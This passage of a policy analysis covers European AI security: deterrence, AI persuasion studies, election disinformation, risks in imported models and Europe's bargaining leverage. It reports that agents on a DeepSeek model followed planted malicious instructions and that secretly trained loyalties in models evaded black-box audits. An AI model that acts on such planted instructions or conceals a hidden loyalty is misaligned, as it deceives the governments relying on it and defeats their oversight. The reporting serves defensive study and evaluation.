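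In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive attack. This approach would need at least some cooperation between the United States and China. MAIM's supporters can fairly answer that their scheme is meant for a world where such cooperation fails.

### Could a European state make such a threat?

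To deter a rival by threatening to disable its AI project, a European state would have to be able to detect the project, disable it and withstand the response, and the rival would have to believe that the state could do all three. Russia, the most hostile of Europe's possible rivals, has no frontier AI project to threaten.

Britain and France have serious intelligence services, and nuclear weapons to discourage a military reply. But their threat against China would add little to an American one, and China could respond by withholding materials that European industry needs. Neither country would look credible acting alone, though they might contribute intelligence to a joint effort led by Washington.

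A European threat against an American project would be even less believable, because Washington could respond by cutting off the satellites, software and AI models that European states depend on. Sabotage would also gain Europe little even if it succeeded. If it set the leading American developer back by six months, European developers that trail by 6 to 12 months would at best catch up with it. The main beneficiary would be the American or Chinese company in second place, which would take the lead.

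Smaller European states could not threaten a rival with attack. Europe could more believably threaten to slow a rival by withholding the chipmaking machines it controls, because refusing to sell them is not an attack and a government can reverse the decision.

European states could still become targets if the United States and China adopted MAIM. A data centre near Frankfurt that trained an American frontier model would be part of an American project, whoever owned the land. Before approving a data centre, a government should ask the company behind it whether it will train frontier models there or only run finished ones for customers. Any training site should be kept away from cities and off the power lines that supply hospitals.

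## Political manipulation and hidden control of imported AI

A rival that changes what voters and officials believe may get the policies it wants without attacking or openly threatening anyone. It could use AI to persuade people directly, or it could shape the AI systems that a European government relies on for advice.

### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. The team, mostly from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

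The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The table shows by how many points each group moved participants' ratings compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
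| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models won mainly because they wrote more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when a partner's claims were false.

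In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Changing people's opinions also may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Tappin and others from the same team, found that AI could get people to sign real petitions, but that its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. Neither study measured effects on voting.

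If the advantage comes from speed and volume, a rival probably doesn't need the best model to persuade people, because older and open-weight models also write quickly, but it does need an audience. Suppose a million people vote in the Baltic state, and a hostile service gets 20,000 of them into long conversations and persuades one in 25 to switch sides. That moves the margin between two parties by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. At the same rate, a chatbot that 400,000 voters already use for political questions would move it by 3.2 points. These numbers are invented, but the supplier of a popular chatbot could probably influence an election far more than a foreign agency with fake accounts, because it already has a large audience.

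### What happened in real elections

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. Of these, 147 involved AI, up from 41 the year before. The service attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It could not attribute the rest, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. It warned that its sample was not representative. It judged that AI-made material had limited impact overall, because much of it was low quality and few real users engaged with it.

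Spain's snap election on 29 November 2026 fits this pattern. Fact-checkers at Newtral examined 1,184 TikTok videos about the vote and found that 251 portrayed it as corrupt, according to la diaria's *Elecciones en España* (2026). Those 251 videos drew only 8% of the views, and ten accounts received three-quarters of those views. A pro-Russian bot network called Matryoshka also circulated fake video reports bearing the logos of El País, Reuters and other outlets. According to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election*, the videos claimed that voting would change nothing while sanctions on Russia continued, and proposed that Spain leave the EU.

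Some of the most widely seen material was domestic. Spain's conservative People's Party published an AI-generated video in which a fake version of the prime minister's wife confessed to getting a university post through her husband. It drew nearly two million views, and most of the nine lawyers consulted by a Spanish newspaper thought it was legal, according to UA.News' *Spain’s opposition shared a deepfake featuring the prime minister’s wife*. Russia is also not the only foreign influence. A network of European fact-checkers names the United States and the MAGA movement among the outside promoters of the claim that student protests proved France was collapsing, in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

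Counting videos and views can't show whether a campaign changed the result. Nobody can observe how Spain would have voted without the fake videos, and an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which would hide a shift large enough to decide a close election. A campaign may also aim for a change too gradual to show up in a single election. According to Radio Svoboda, a joint report by the EEAS and a Ukrainian government centre concludes that Russia mainly wants to build up doubt about letting Ukraine into the EU, and cares less whether people believe any particular fake.

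The experiments and the election evidence are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold a conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, while most campaigns show short videos that people can scroll past. Campaigns could become more effective if they moved to private conversations, which outside monitors can't see. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations, so governments shouldn't take much comfort from the weak results of 2025.

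### Four problems with imported AI

A ministry that uses a foreign model can run into four different problems.

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model favours some views, often because of its training data and without anyone intending it | It describes a trade dispute mostly as American newspapers do |
| Censorship | The developer makes the model avoid or distort certain subjects | It repeats Beijing's official position on Taiwan |
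| Data collection | The supplier keeps what users type | It learns a government's negotiating limits from officials' questions |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone trains the model to favour a person, company or state in secret | It gives sound advice except on contracts that its home government wants to win |

Running an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines prevents most data collection, because the questions never reach the supplier. It doesn't solve the other three problems, which are part of the model itself. An official who sees only the answers also can't easily tell an unintended bias from a hidden loyalty.

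#### Tests of Chinese and American models

Most published tests check for censorship. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. On questions about sensitive subjects, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. A European government should test a model in every language its staff use, because a good result in English is weak evidence of how the model will behave in Estonian or Polish.

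In an earlier round, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted in the material they were working on. The second result may be more worrying for a European ministry, because any attacker, including Russia, could exploit the weakness.

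CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since promoting American AI is part of its job. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". For Europeans, that is also an argument against American models. CAISI's censorship test covered only Chinese Communist Party positions, so a low score for an American model doesn't show that it would give neutral advice about American tariffs or an American claim to Greenland. Neither round of tests included a European model.

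Political training can also affect work that seems unrelated to politics. According to CrowdStrike, a security company cited by Just Security, DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the normal rate were 20%, for example, it would rise to as much as 30%. This could equally be deliberate sabotage or an accidental result of training the model to avoid those subjects.

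#### Russian propaganda in other countries' chatbots

A rival can also influence a model it did not build. The EEAS suspects a Russian network called Portal Kombat of flooding the web with low-quality articles in many languages so that developers will collect them as training data. A chatbot that searches the web could also pick up such articles when it answers a question, without any change to the model.

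Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that researchers found chatbots citing propaganda from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. A citation doesn't prove that the propaganda altered the model's training or that the reader believed it. But publishing propaganda for chatbots to pick up is cheap and needs no advanced AI, and it may work best in less widely spoken languages, which have fewer reliable articles to compete with the false ones.

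#### Detecting a hidden loyalty

Hidden loyalties are the hardest of the four problems to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside testers rarely detected a planted loyalty unless they already knew whom it served. Checks of the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger built the models themselves, so the study is not evidence that a real supplier has planted a loyalty, but it does show that a clean test result is weak reassurance. Most buyers never see the training data, and even developers of open-weight models usually don't publish it.

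Political slant in a model is harder to detect when it is confined to a narrow topic. If a model slants one answer in 1,000 at random, a tester who asks 3,000 questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one slanted answer, though the tester still has to recognise it. If the model slants only its advice about one defence contract, the tester will find nothing unless one of the questions is about that contract.

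### Choosing and testing suppliers

The most dependable protection is to avoid using a supplier's models for decisions in which its home government has a stake. A foreign ministry could let an American model translate letters but not advise on a trade dispute with Washington. It could also bar Chinese models from work on China. This rule works even if nobody can detect a hidden loyalty in a model, because it removes the opportunity to act on one.

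How much performance the state loses depends on which suppliers it excludes. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A ministry with access to American models therefore loses little capability by refusing Chinese ones. If it refuses both, it is left mainly with European-built models, which are weaker still. For a few very sensitive posts, the safest choice may be human advisers who don't use AI, though they will work more slowly.

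A national ban on Chinese models would be more burdensome and less effective than rules for government purchases. According to Just Security, such a ban is bound to fail because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. It would also restrict companies and researchers whose work has no bearing on national security. Purchasing rules avoid most of these problems, provided they also cover models built into other products, such as the Chinese company Zhipu's models in the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf.

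A purchase contract should require the supplier to name every model inside the product and state what data it keeps. It should also give the ministry the right to test each update before its staff use it, since a test of one version proves little about the next. These terms will delay updates, and some suppliers may refuse to sell to a small country that insists on them.

Governments can also test models together, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cyber skills, but European institutes could add tests of political behaviour. For example, they could ask a model whether a small state should retaliate against tariffs from the United States, then ask the same question about Brazil. The two cases differ in real ways, so an expert would have to judge whether any difference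 in the advice is reasonable.

### Checking advice in daily use

Officials can ask models from two different countries the same important question and examine any disagreement. This should work fairly well for detecting a loyalty that only one supplier has planted in its model. It works less well against propaganda on the web, because both models may have learned from the same false articles. Models may also share errors if one developer trained its model on another's answers.

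Comparing two models' answers could add considerable work. If a ministry puts 1,000 questions a week to both models, and they disagree 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to manipulation, staff must review 100 false alarms. At half an hour each, that takes 50 hours, more than one full-time job. Sending a confidential question to two outside suppliers also doubles the number of companies that see it. The ministry should use this check only for important decisions and run at least one of the models on its own machines.

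A cheaper safeguard is for ministries to record each question they ask an AI, its answer, the model version and the decision that followed. Records can't stop bad advice, but if a ministry starts keeping them in 2026 and investigators discover in 2028 that the model has a hidden loyalty, they can find the decisions it may have affected. They can also look for patterns that no single answer would reveal, such as a model repeatedly recommending companies from the same country.

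The records would be valuable to spies, and staff may dislike having managers read every question they ask. Some might use a chatbot on their own phones instead, which would leave the ministry with no record. Strict limits on who can read the records, and a fixed date for deleting them, would reduce both problems.

### Protecting elections without controlling speech

Labelling AI-made material may do little to reduce its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make AI-written messages less persuasive. The People's Party video carried a label, but in small and nearly transparent type. Labels are still worth requiring, because viewers have a right to know that a confession never took place.

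Governments differ widely in how far they police online platforms. During Spain's campaign, the national regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). France's regulator has ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of Russian media under EU sanctions. It will also make leading video creators follow television's rules on political balance during the 2027 presidential election, with penalties if they don't.

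The French order against Russian outlets is easier to defend than the rule for creators, because it applies to organisations already under EU sanctions, while the rule restricts the political speech of French citizens. The rule may lead some creators to avoid politics altogether, and a future government could use the same power against its critics. How much either measure will protect voters is also uncertain, since anonymous networks can open new accounts and neither measure covers private conversations with a chatbot.

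Election monitors could limit this danger by targeting deception about identity, such as fake accounts and forged news reports, and leaving opinions alone. They should also publish their evidence, so the public can check whether a supposed foreign campaign was foreign. That matters because the EEAS could not attribute 65% of the incidents it recorded. Monitors also have to decide when to stay silent, because a public warning about a video with 500 views may give it thousands more.

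Public media can help by giving people reliable information before a campaign starts. The persuasion experiments offer weak support for this, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But the researchers did not test whether news coverage reduces AI's lead, and people who follow the news closely may differ in other ways.

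A public broadcaster also needs protection from its own government, or it becomes another means of manipulation. Secure funding and a board that ministers can't dismiss would give the government less control, but they would make viewers more likely to believe the broadcaster when it says a video carrying its logo is fake.

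## What bargaining power Europe has

A European state that wants an ally to keep supplying AI, or a rival to drop a demand, needs to be able to withhold something the other side values. Its bargaining power depends on how much the other side would lose by refusing, how much the state itself would lose by carrying out its threat, and how soon each would feel the loss.

Timing can decide whether retaliation works. Suppose an American cut-off costs Europe €2 billion a month. Europe responds by withholding a product, which costs its own companies another €1 billion a month from the start. The United States loses €10 billion a month, but only after a year. By then Europe has lost €36 billion. If Washington expects Europe to give in within six months, it has little reason to worry about losses that begin after a year.

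The table applies the three quantities to Europe's main assets in a dispute with the United States.

| Asset | What the United States would lose | What Europe would lose | When the losses begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's chipmaking machines | A growing share of its advanced chips | ASML's sales, some of its own chip supply | Months to years for the US, almost at once for Europe |
| The single market | Sales in its largest trading partner | Cheaper or better American products | Soon after a decision, which may take many months |
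| American data centres in Europe | Computing capacity | The same capacity, and future investment | Minutes |
| Factories and industrial data | Help in competing with China | Export income | Years |

### ASML

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that used in the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chipmakers can get finer patterns out of a DUV machine by printing a layer in several passes, as China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, does, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. Negele and colleagues describe Huawei's Ascend 910C as only a partial exception to the rule that advanced AI chips need EUV.

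A second supplier of EUV machines is unlikely to appear soon. Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to develop them and failed. The laser alone in ASML's machine has 457,329 parts. A Chinese company, SiCarrier, is reportedly working on its own EUV machine.

ASML is therefore a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot soon replace. But it sells its machines to chipmakers, and the most important one for AI is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors. If Europe withheld machines to put pressure on Washington, it would hurt Taiwan first and American AI companies later, when TSMC had fewer chips to sell.

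#### How soon a cut-off would hurt

Europe could refuse to deliver new machines, and it could also stop servicing the ones in use. A chipmaker that gets no new machines can keep making as many chips as before but can't expand. Without servicing and spare parts, its existing machines gradually deteriorate.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the world's EUV capacity normally grows by 20% a year, and 3% of working machines stop each month if nobody services them.

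| Time since the cut-off | Shortfall with no new machines | Shortfall with no new machines and no servicing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 6 months | 9% | 24% |
| 1 year | 17% | 42% |
| 2 years | 31% | 67% |

The real figures depend on how many spare parts chipmakers hold and how much of the servicing their own engineers can do. AI developers would probably feel the shortage later than the table suggests, because a chip takes months to make and chips already in data centres would keep running. Chipmakers could also use their remaining capacity for AI chips, which are very profitable, and make fewer phone chips.

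An ASML cut-off would have been useless as a direct response to the American order of June 2026, which lasted 18 days, because a cut-off would take much longer than that to reduce chip output. But investors would probably sell shares in American chip and AI companies on the day Europe announced one, though European shares would fall too. An American president might care more about the American losses than about chip output two years later.

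#### What limits its use

ASML depends on American technology, including the light sources from its Cymer division in the United States. If the US government stopped Cymer from shipping them, ASML would struggle to finish new EUV machines for any customer.

The United States also claims the authority to apply its export controls to goods made abroad. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign goods that are a direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from equipment that is. This includes most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Negele and colleagues think a refusal to supply TSMC could violate the rule. That is doubtful, because export controls normally forbid sales rather than require them. The rule is a much clearer obstacle if Europe wants to sell EUV machines to China, because it is designed to forbid such sales.

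Europe's wider dependence on the United States makes a European threat less believable. Washington could respond by withholding intelligence, cloud services or energy, and Europe would feel some of those losses within hours. Negele and colleagues call the result "a kind of mutual deterrence". But Europe is more exposed, because it relies on American military protection and the United States does not rely on Europe's in the same way.

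The last limit is that one member state would take most of the risk while the others shared the benefit. Export licences are mainly a national matter, so the Dutch government would have to refuse the licence and face most of the retaliation, even if the dispute had begun over a cloud service in Spain. The EU could reduce this problem and make the threat more credible by agreeing in advance to compensate the Netherlands for lost sales and tax revenue.

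#### Using ASML against China

Europe has already used up much of this leverage. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked EUV exports to China and later tightened controls on some DUV machines. Negele and colleagues conclude that these restrictions significantly slowed China's progress. Huawei reportedly made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese firms imported around a million American ones in 2024.

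Europe could still stop more DUV sales, but ASML has no monopoly on DUV machines. SMIC is testing one made by the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng, and tighter controls would give Chinese chipmakers another reason to buy from Yuliangsheng. China could also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. It has suspended some export controls on these materials, but only until 10 January 2027.

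Europe's most practical use of ASML may be to bargain over cooperation that the United States requests. If the United States wants tighter controls on DUV servicing in China, the Netherlands could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. Refusing would do Europe very little harm and would affect the United States immediately. The Netherlands can't demand very much, because the United States could try to impose the control itself through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. But that would be slower and would anger an ally whose engineers have to carry out the policy.

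### The single market

The EU has about 440 million consumers and accounts for roughly 17% of world GDP. Its trade with the United States came to $976 billion in 2024, more than Mexico's $840 billion or China's $582 billion. The EU has often made other countries accept conditions in return for access to its market. Switzerland, for example, had to accept free movement of people.

Negele and colleagues suggest using the same approach for AI. The EU could ask American developers to commit to how capable the models they sell in Europe will be, or how much computing capacity they will reserve for European customers. Developers have good reason to consider this, because some forecasts put the cost of a single training run in 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company spending that much needs customers abroad.

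Threatening to block American AI is a weak form of pressure because carrying out the threat would cut off the access Europe fears losing to Washington. Europe would do better to threaten restrictions on American products it can replace, such as some farm goods or consultancy contracts. Those restrictions would not hurt AI developers directly, but they would give other American industries a reason to complain to their government.

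Market power also works through regulation. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because separate versions of a product are expensive, a tendency known as the Brussels effect. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Leicht thinks this power has recently begun to fail. Donald Trump's return to the White House may be one reason. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, says in IEP Bocconi's *Alberto Alemanno* (2026) that it had a "chilling effect" on EU regulators, who have delayed a major decision on Google. He expects this to change now that November's midterm elections have weakened the US administration. If he is right, Europe's leverage depends on American politics as well as on the size of its market.

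#### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's strongest trade tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The European Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. EU governments then have roughly eight to ten weeks to vote on whether coercion has taken place. If they find coercion and negotiations fail, the Commission can propose countermeasures, including tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and weaker protection for intellectual property.

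The governments decide by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single country can veto a decision, but four countries with more than 35% of the population can block one, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland together have about 37% of the population, and all four have a lot to lose in a trade war with the United States. This makes the failed vote in Europe 2031 one of the more believable parts of that story.

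Under the procedure, governments could take six months just to agree that coercion occurred. They can threaten to start the procedure much earlier, and the threat may be enough if Washington expects the vote to succeed. To save time, the Commission could prepare lists of countermeasures now and ask governments which ones they would support.

The EU would also have had trouble calling the June order coercion under the regulation's definition, because the order named no European policy that Washington wanted changed and was presumably about security. A supplier that reserves scarce computing capacity for customers at home could fall outside the regulation for the same reason. The regulation also does not protect the UK or Norway, which would have to negotiate alone or persuade the EU to act alongside them.

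### Data-centre sites in exchange for access

American AI companies need electricity, land and permits, and Europe could offer all three in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Forethought recommends that middle powers host secure data centres on these terms. It argues that the companies would benefit too, because facilities abroad would make them less dependent on their own government. Europe 2031 proposes a similar exchange, in which American cloud companies receive help with energy and permits.

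This leverage acts faster than any other Europe could have, because a government can cut the power to a building within minutes, about as quickly as a developer can switch off a model. But a power cut hurts customers elsewhere only if Europe hosts more of a developer's capacity than Europeans use. Suppose a developer has 10% of its computing capacity in Europe but needs 20% of its total capacity to serve European users. If it abandoned both the sites and the users, it would have 90% of its capacity left for 80% of its demand. It would lose revenue, but service elsewhere would be unaffected. If Europe hosted 30%, the developer would have 70% of its capacity left for 80% of its demand, and American customers would run short.

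Europe hosts only a small share of the world's AI compute, nearly 5%. Filling new data centres would require chips from American companies, and Washington can limit their export. It already tries to control who uses them. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

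A government in a serious dispute might do better to take control of a data centre than to cut its power, because it could then run open-weight models on the chips. Either step would frighten investors for years, so it makes sense only in response to a long and deliberate cut-off.

If Europe grants the land, permits and cheap electricity at the start but receives access over the next 15 years, it will have little left to withhold. Governments should release power and permits in stages, each conditional on continued access. They should also avoid giving all the best sites to American companies. ASML and the French developer Mistral agreed in December 2026 to develop computing capacity in Europe, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports, and they will need electricity too.

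### A coalition of middle powers

European states could bargain together with other countries that depend on American AI. Forethought has in mind liberal democracies with some influence over AI, particularly the UK, other European states, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Alemanno would include Canada and thinks such an alliance could also protect its members' supply chains. The table is based on Leicht's account of what different countries contribute, with details on chips from Negele and colleagues and on Japan from The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

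| Country | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines |
| Germany | Optics for those machines, industrial capacity |
| Taiwan | Factories for the most advanced chips |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, robotics |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials, robotics, industrial capacity |

The proposals differ in what they ask for. Forethought wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. Leicht wants continued access to compute and civilian models, and a place under an ally's AI-backed "security umbrella". Europe 2031 asks mainly for guaranteed access. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot*, more modestly proposes that Canada and the EU jointly demand more visibility into unreleased models. Washington could grant this much more easily than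 equal access, and it would help governments notice when a developer is pulling ahead.

Leicht advises each country to find a bottleneck, something that remains scarce as AI gets cheaper, and trade it for access to AI. This does not require a formal coalition. He treats AI as a multiplier on the productivity of existing factories and armies. If China had 180 units of industrial capacity and the United States had 100, American AI would have to raise output per unit 1.8 times as much as Chinese AI for the United States to draw level. If allies added another 60 units, the required advantage would fall to about 1.13 times. In a close race, Washington would therefore have a strong reason to keep German and Japanese factories supplied with good AI.

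This argument holds as long as the AI race stays close and factories matter. It is weaker if AI helps the United States build its own factories quickly, or if Washington mainly wants AI for cyber operations. Leicht himself advises governments to negotiate early because he expects their terms to get worse.

A coalition would help in different ways depending on what its members withheld. An AI chip needs a Dutch machine, a Taiwanese factory and usually Korean memory, so any one of the three countries could hold up production alone. Acting together would add little to the disruption, but it would spread the retaliation and make it harder for Washington to single out the Dutch. With industrial goods, Germany and Japan would have to act together, because if only Germany withheld its output, American buyers could turn to Japan.

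The main obstacle is that these countries face different dangers. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection against neighbours that could attack, so neither is likely to stop chip exports if a European hospital loses its AI supplier. A more realistic agreement would commit members not to profit when one of them is cut off, and to share spare computing capacity with that member until the cut-off ends.

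#### Buying influence as a customer or shareholder

Forethought also thinks middle powers should use so much American AI that developers would lose heavily by cutting them off. Heavier use would increase both sides' losses from a cutoff, but a ministry would lose its tools at once, while the developer would lose revenue over months. Heavy use therefore gives Europe leverage only if its organisations have a working backup.

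Another suggestion is that Europe invest in AI companies once they go public, in exchange for guaranteed access. A large shareholder could get executives to argue harder against export restrictions. But it could not overrule an order from Washington, and its shares would lose value if the company lost its European customers.

### Forethought's more drastic ideas and the risk of retaliation

Forethought argues that if the United States refused middle powers access altogether, they would have to be prepared to side with China. This would mean threatening to sell semiconductor equipment and chips to China instead of the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside what most governments would now discuss.

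A threat to side with China would carry some weight because Washington would face a gain for its main competitor as well as its own loss. But a European government would struggle to make the threat credible. China gives material support to Russia, so a Baltic state would be asking its enemy's most important partner for protection. The United States could also block many sales of Chinese technology, and Europe would only be switching its dependence to another foreign supplier, whose models are months behind. Buying some Chinese technology is a more credible option than changing sides, and it already worries Washington.

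A second idea, which Forethought credits to the AI Futures Project, is for allies to demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Forethought imagines this at a late stage, when the United States might otherwise become powerful enough to break its promises safely. Forethought also mentions placing data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

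A kill switch would solve the timing problem, because the United States would lose its AI as fast as its allies lost theirs. But accepting one would be an extraordinary concession for a nuclear power. Hackers or a reckless ally might use the switch, and an American president would probably treat its use as an act of war. European states would need enormous bargaining power to obtain such a switch, and with that much they could probably secure access by safer means.

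Under the third proposal, middle powers would demand that the United States design any superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else. Forethought, which made the proposal, also raises the strongest objection to it, that the promise would bind the United States only if nobody there could retrain, replace or shut down the system. Americans would have to give an AI permanent political and military power, and other countries would have to verify this.

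European governments would do better to ask for less. They could ask to see the written rules for how the powerful AI used by the US government should behave, and argue that military systems should obey international law. This would give American officials and engineers a published standard to cite when they objected to an order, though it would not stop a determined president.

Forethought acknowledges that stronger middle powers could make war more likely and competition in AI more reckless. Retaliation is the more immediate danger. A state that threatens a large reprisal over a small dispute, such as a delayed software release, may start a trade war. Europe's threats should be proportionate to the harm it has suffered and easy to withdraw when the other side gives way, so it should threaten to suspend a public contract, for example, rather than to abandon an alliance.

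### Does paying for access deepen dependence?

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she attacks the idea that America should build the models while Europe supplies the factories. A model inside an industrial company would need access to the company's designs, customer contracts, prices and trade secrets, and would process them on an American cloud provider's machines. She doubts that the information would stay in Europe.

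Her economic argument is about outside options, meaning what each side can do if the deal fails. Suppose an American model raises a German machine maker's profits by €20 million a year before the company pays for it. If an open-weight model would raise them by €15 million after all costs, the American supplier can charge at most €5 million a year before switching makes sense. But if the company has built its production around the American model for ten years, and the difficulty of switching has reduced the value of the alternative to €3 million, the supplier can charge up to €17 million.

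Caffarra adds that Europe has been through this before. European businesses built themselves around American search engines and app stores, expecting a fair share of the profits, and had few alternatives when the terms changed. She exaggerates when she says that contracts are almost never enforceable in the long term, since companies often win disputes over long contracts. But the people who draft a contract can't foresee every change in a technology that moves this fast.

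Caffarra's account of lock-in is convincing. It does not follow that European companies should avoid frontier models, because a company that refuses the best tool may lose business to a competitor in Korea that uses it. The remedy is to stay able to switch providers, by storing industrial data in formats other models can read and running part of the work on a second system. Open-weight models make this possible today, and Caffarra is right that many arguments for paying any price for frontier models ignore them.

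Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe needs the most useful models more than the most powerful ones, which is probably right for most offices. He also claims that no superpower can use AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the world order. This is too reassuring, because Washington cut off foreign users in June without bringing it down.

### Pax Silica

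The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring allies together on the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things that AI needs. The EU joined in late June 2026, on the same day as the Netherlands, Germany and Greece, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The American suspension of Anthropic's two models was still in force then, and nothing suggests that Brussels made its signature conditional on ending it.

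France was the loudest critic of Pax Silica. It called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The European Commission replied that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. The political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, quoted in infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, sees an American effort to secure the entire AI value chain, from raw materials to paying customers.

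Members have received little so far. According to Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*, the projects at the June summit included a training programme with Stanford University and a platform to speed up shipments through Panama, with $50 million of American money. Neither would help a European ministry keep its AI model.

In November the United States proposed a broader declaration on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected, and Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* describes their objections in more detail. Some governments thought the terms "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" were too vague, and feared that the United States would introduce restrictions and then expect allies to copy them. They also worried that a working group on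 "pro-innovation" policy would become a way to press the EU to weaken its AI rules.

Vocabulary was also in dispute. The Trump administration now says "super intelligence" where others say artificial intelligence, and the Commission wanted a note explaining that the term meant AI in the EU. Bello points out that the American order that introduced the term defines it as covering the same technologies as AI. She objects that if every AI system counts as superintelligence, governments can no longer use the word for a threshold that triggers stricter checks.

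The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Neither the EU nor any member state signed that day. EU governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate only four days earlier. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands expected to sign within days. An editorial in The Standard after the Shenzhen summit that month still counted only ten signatories.

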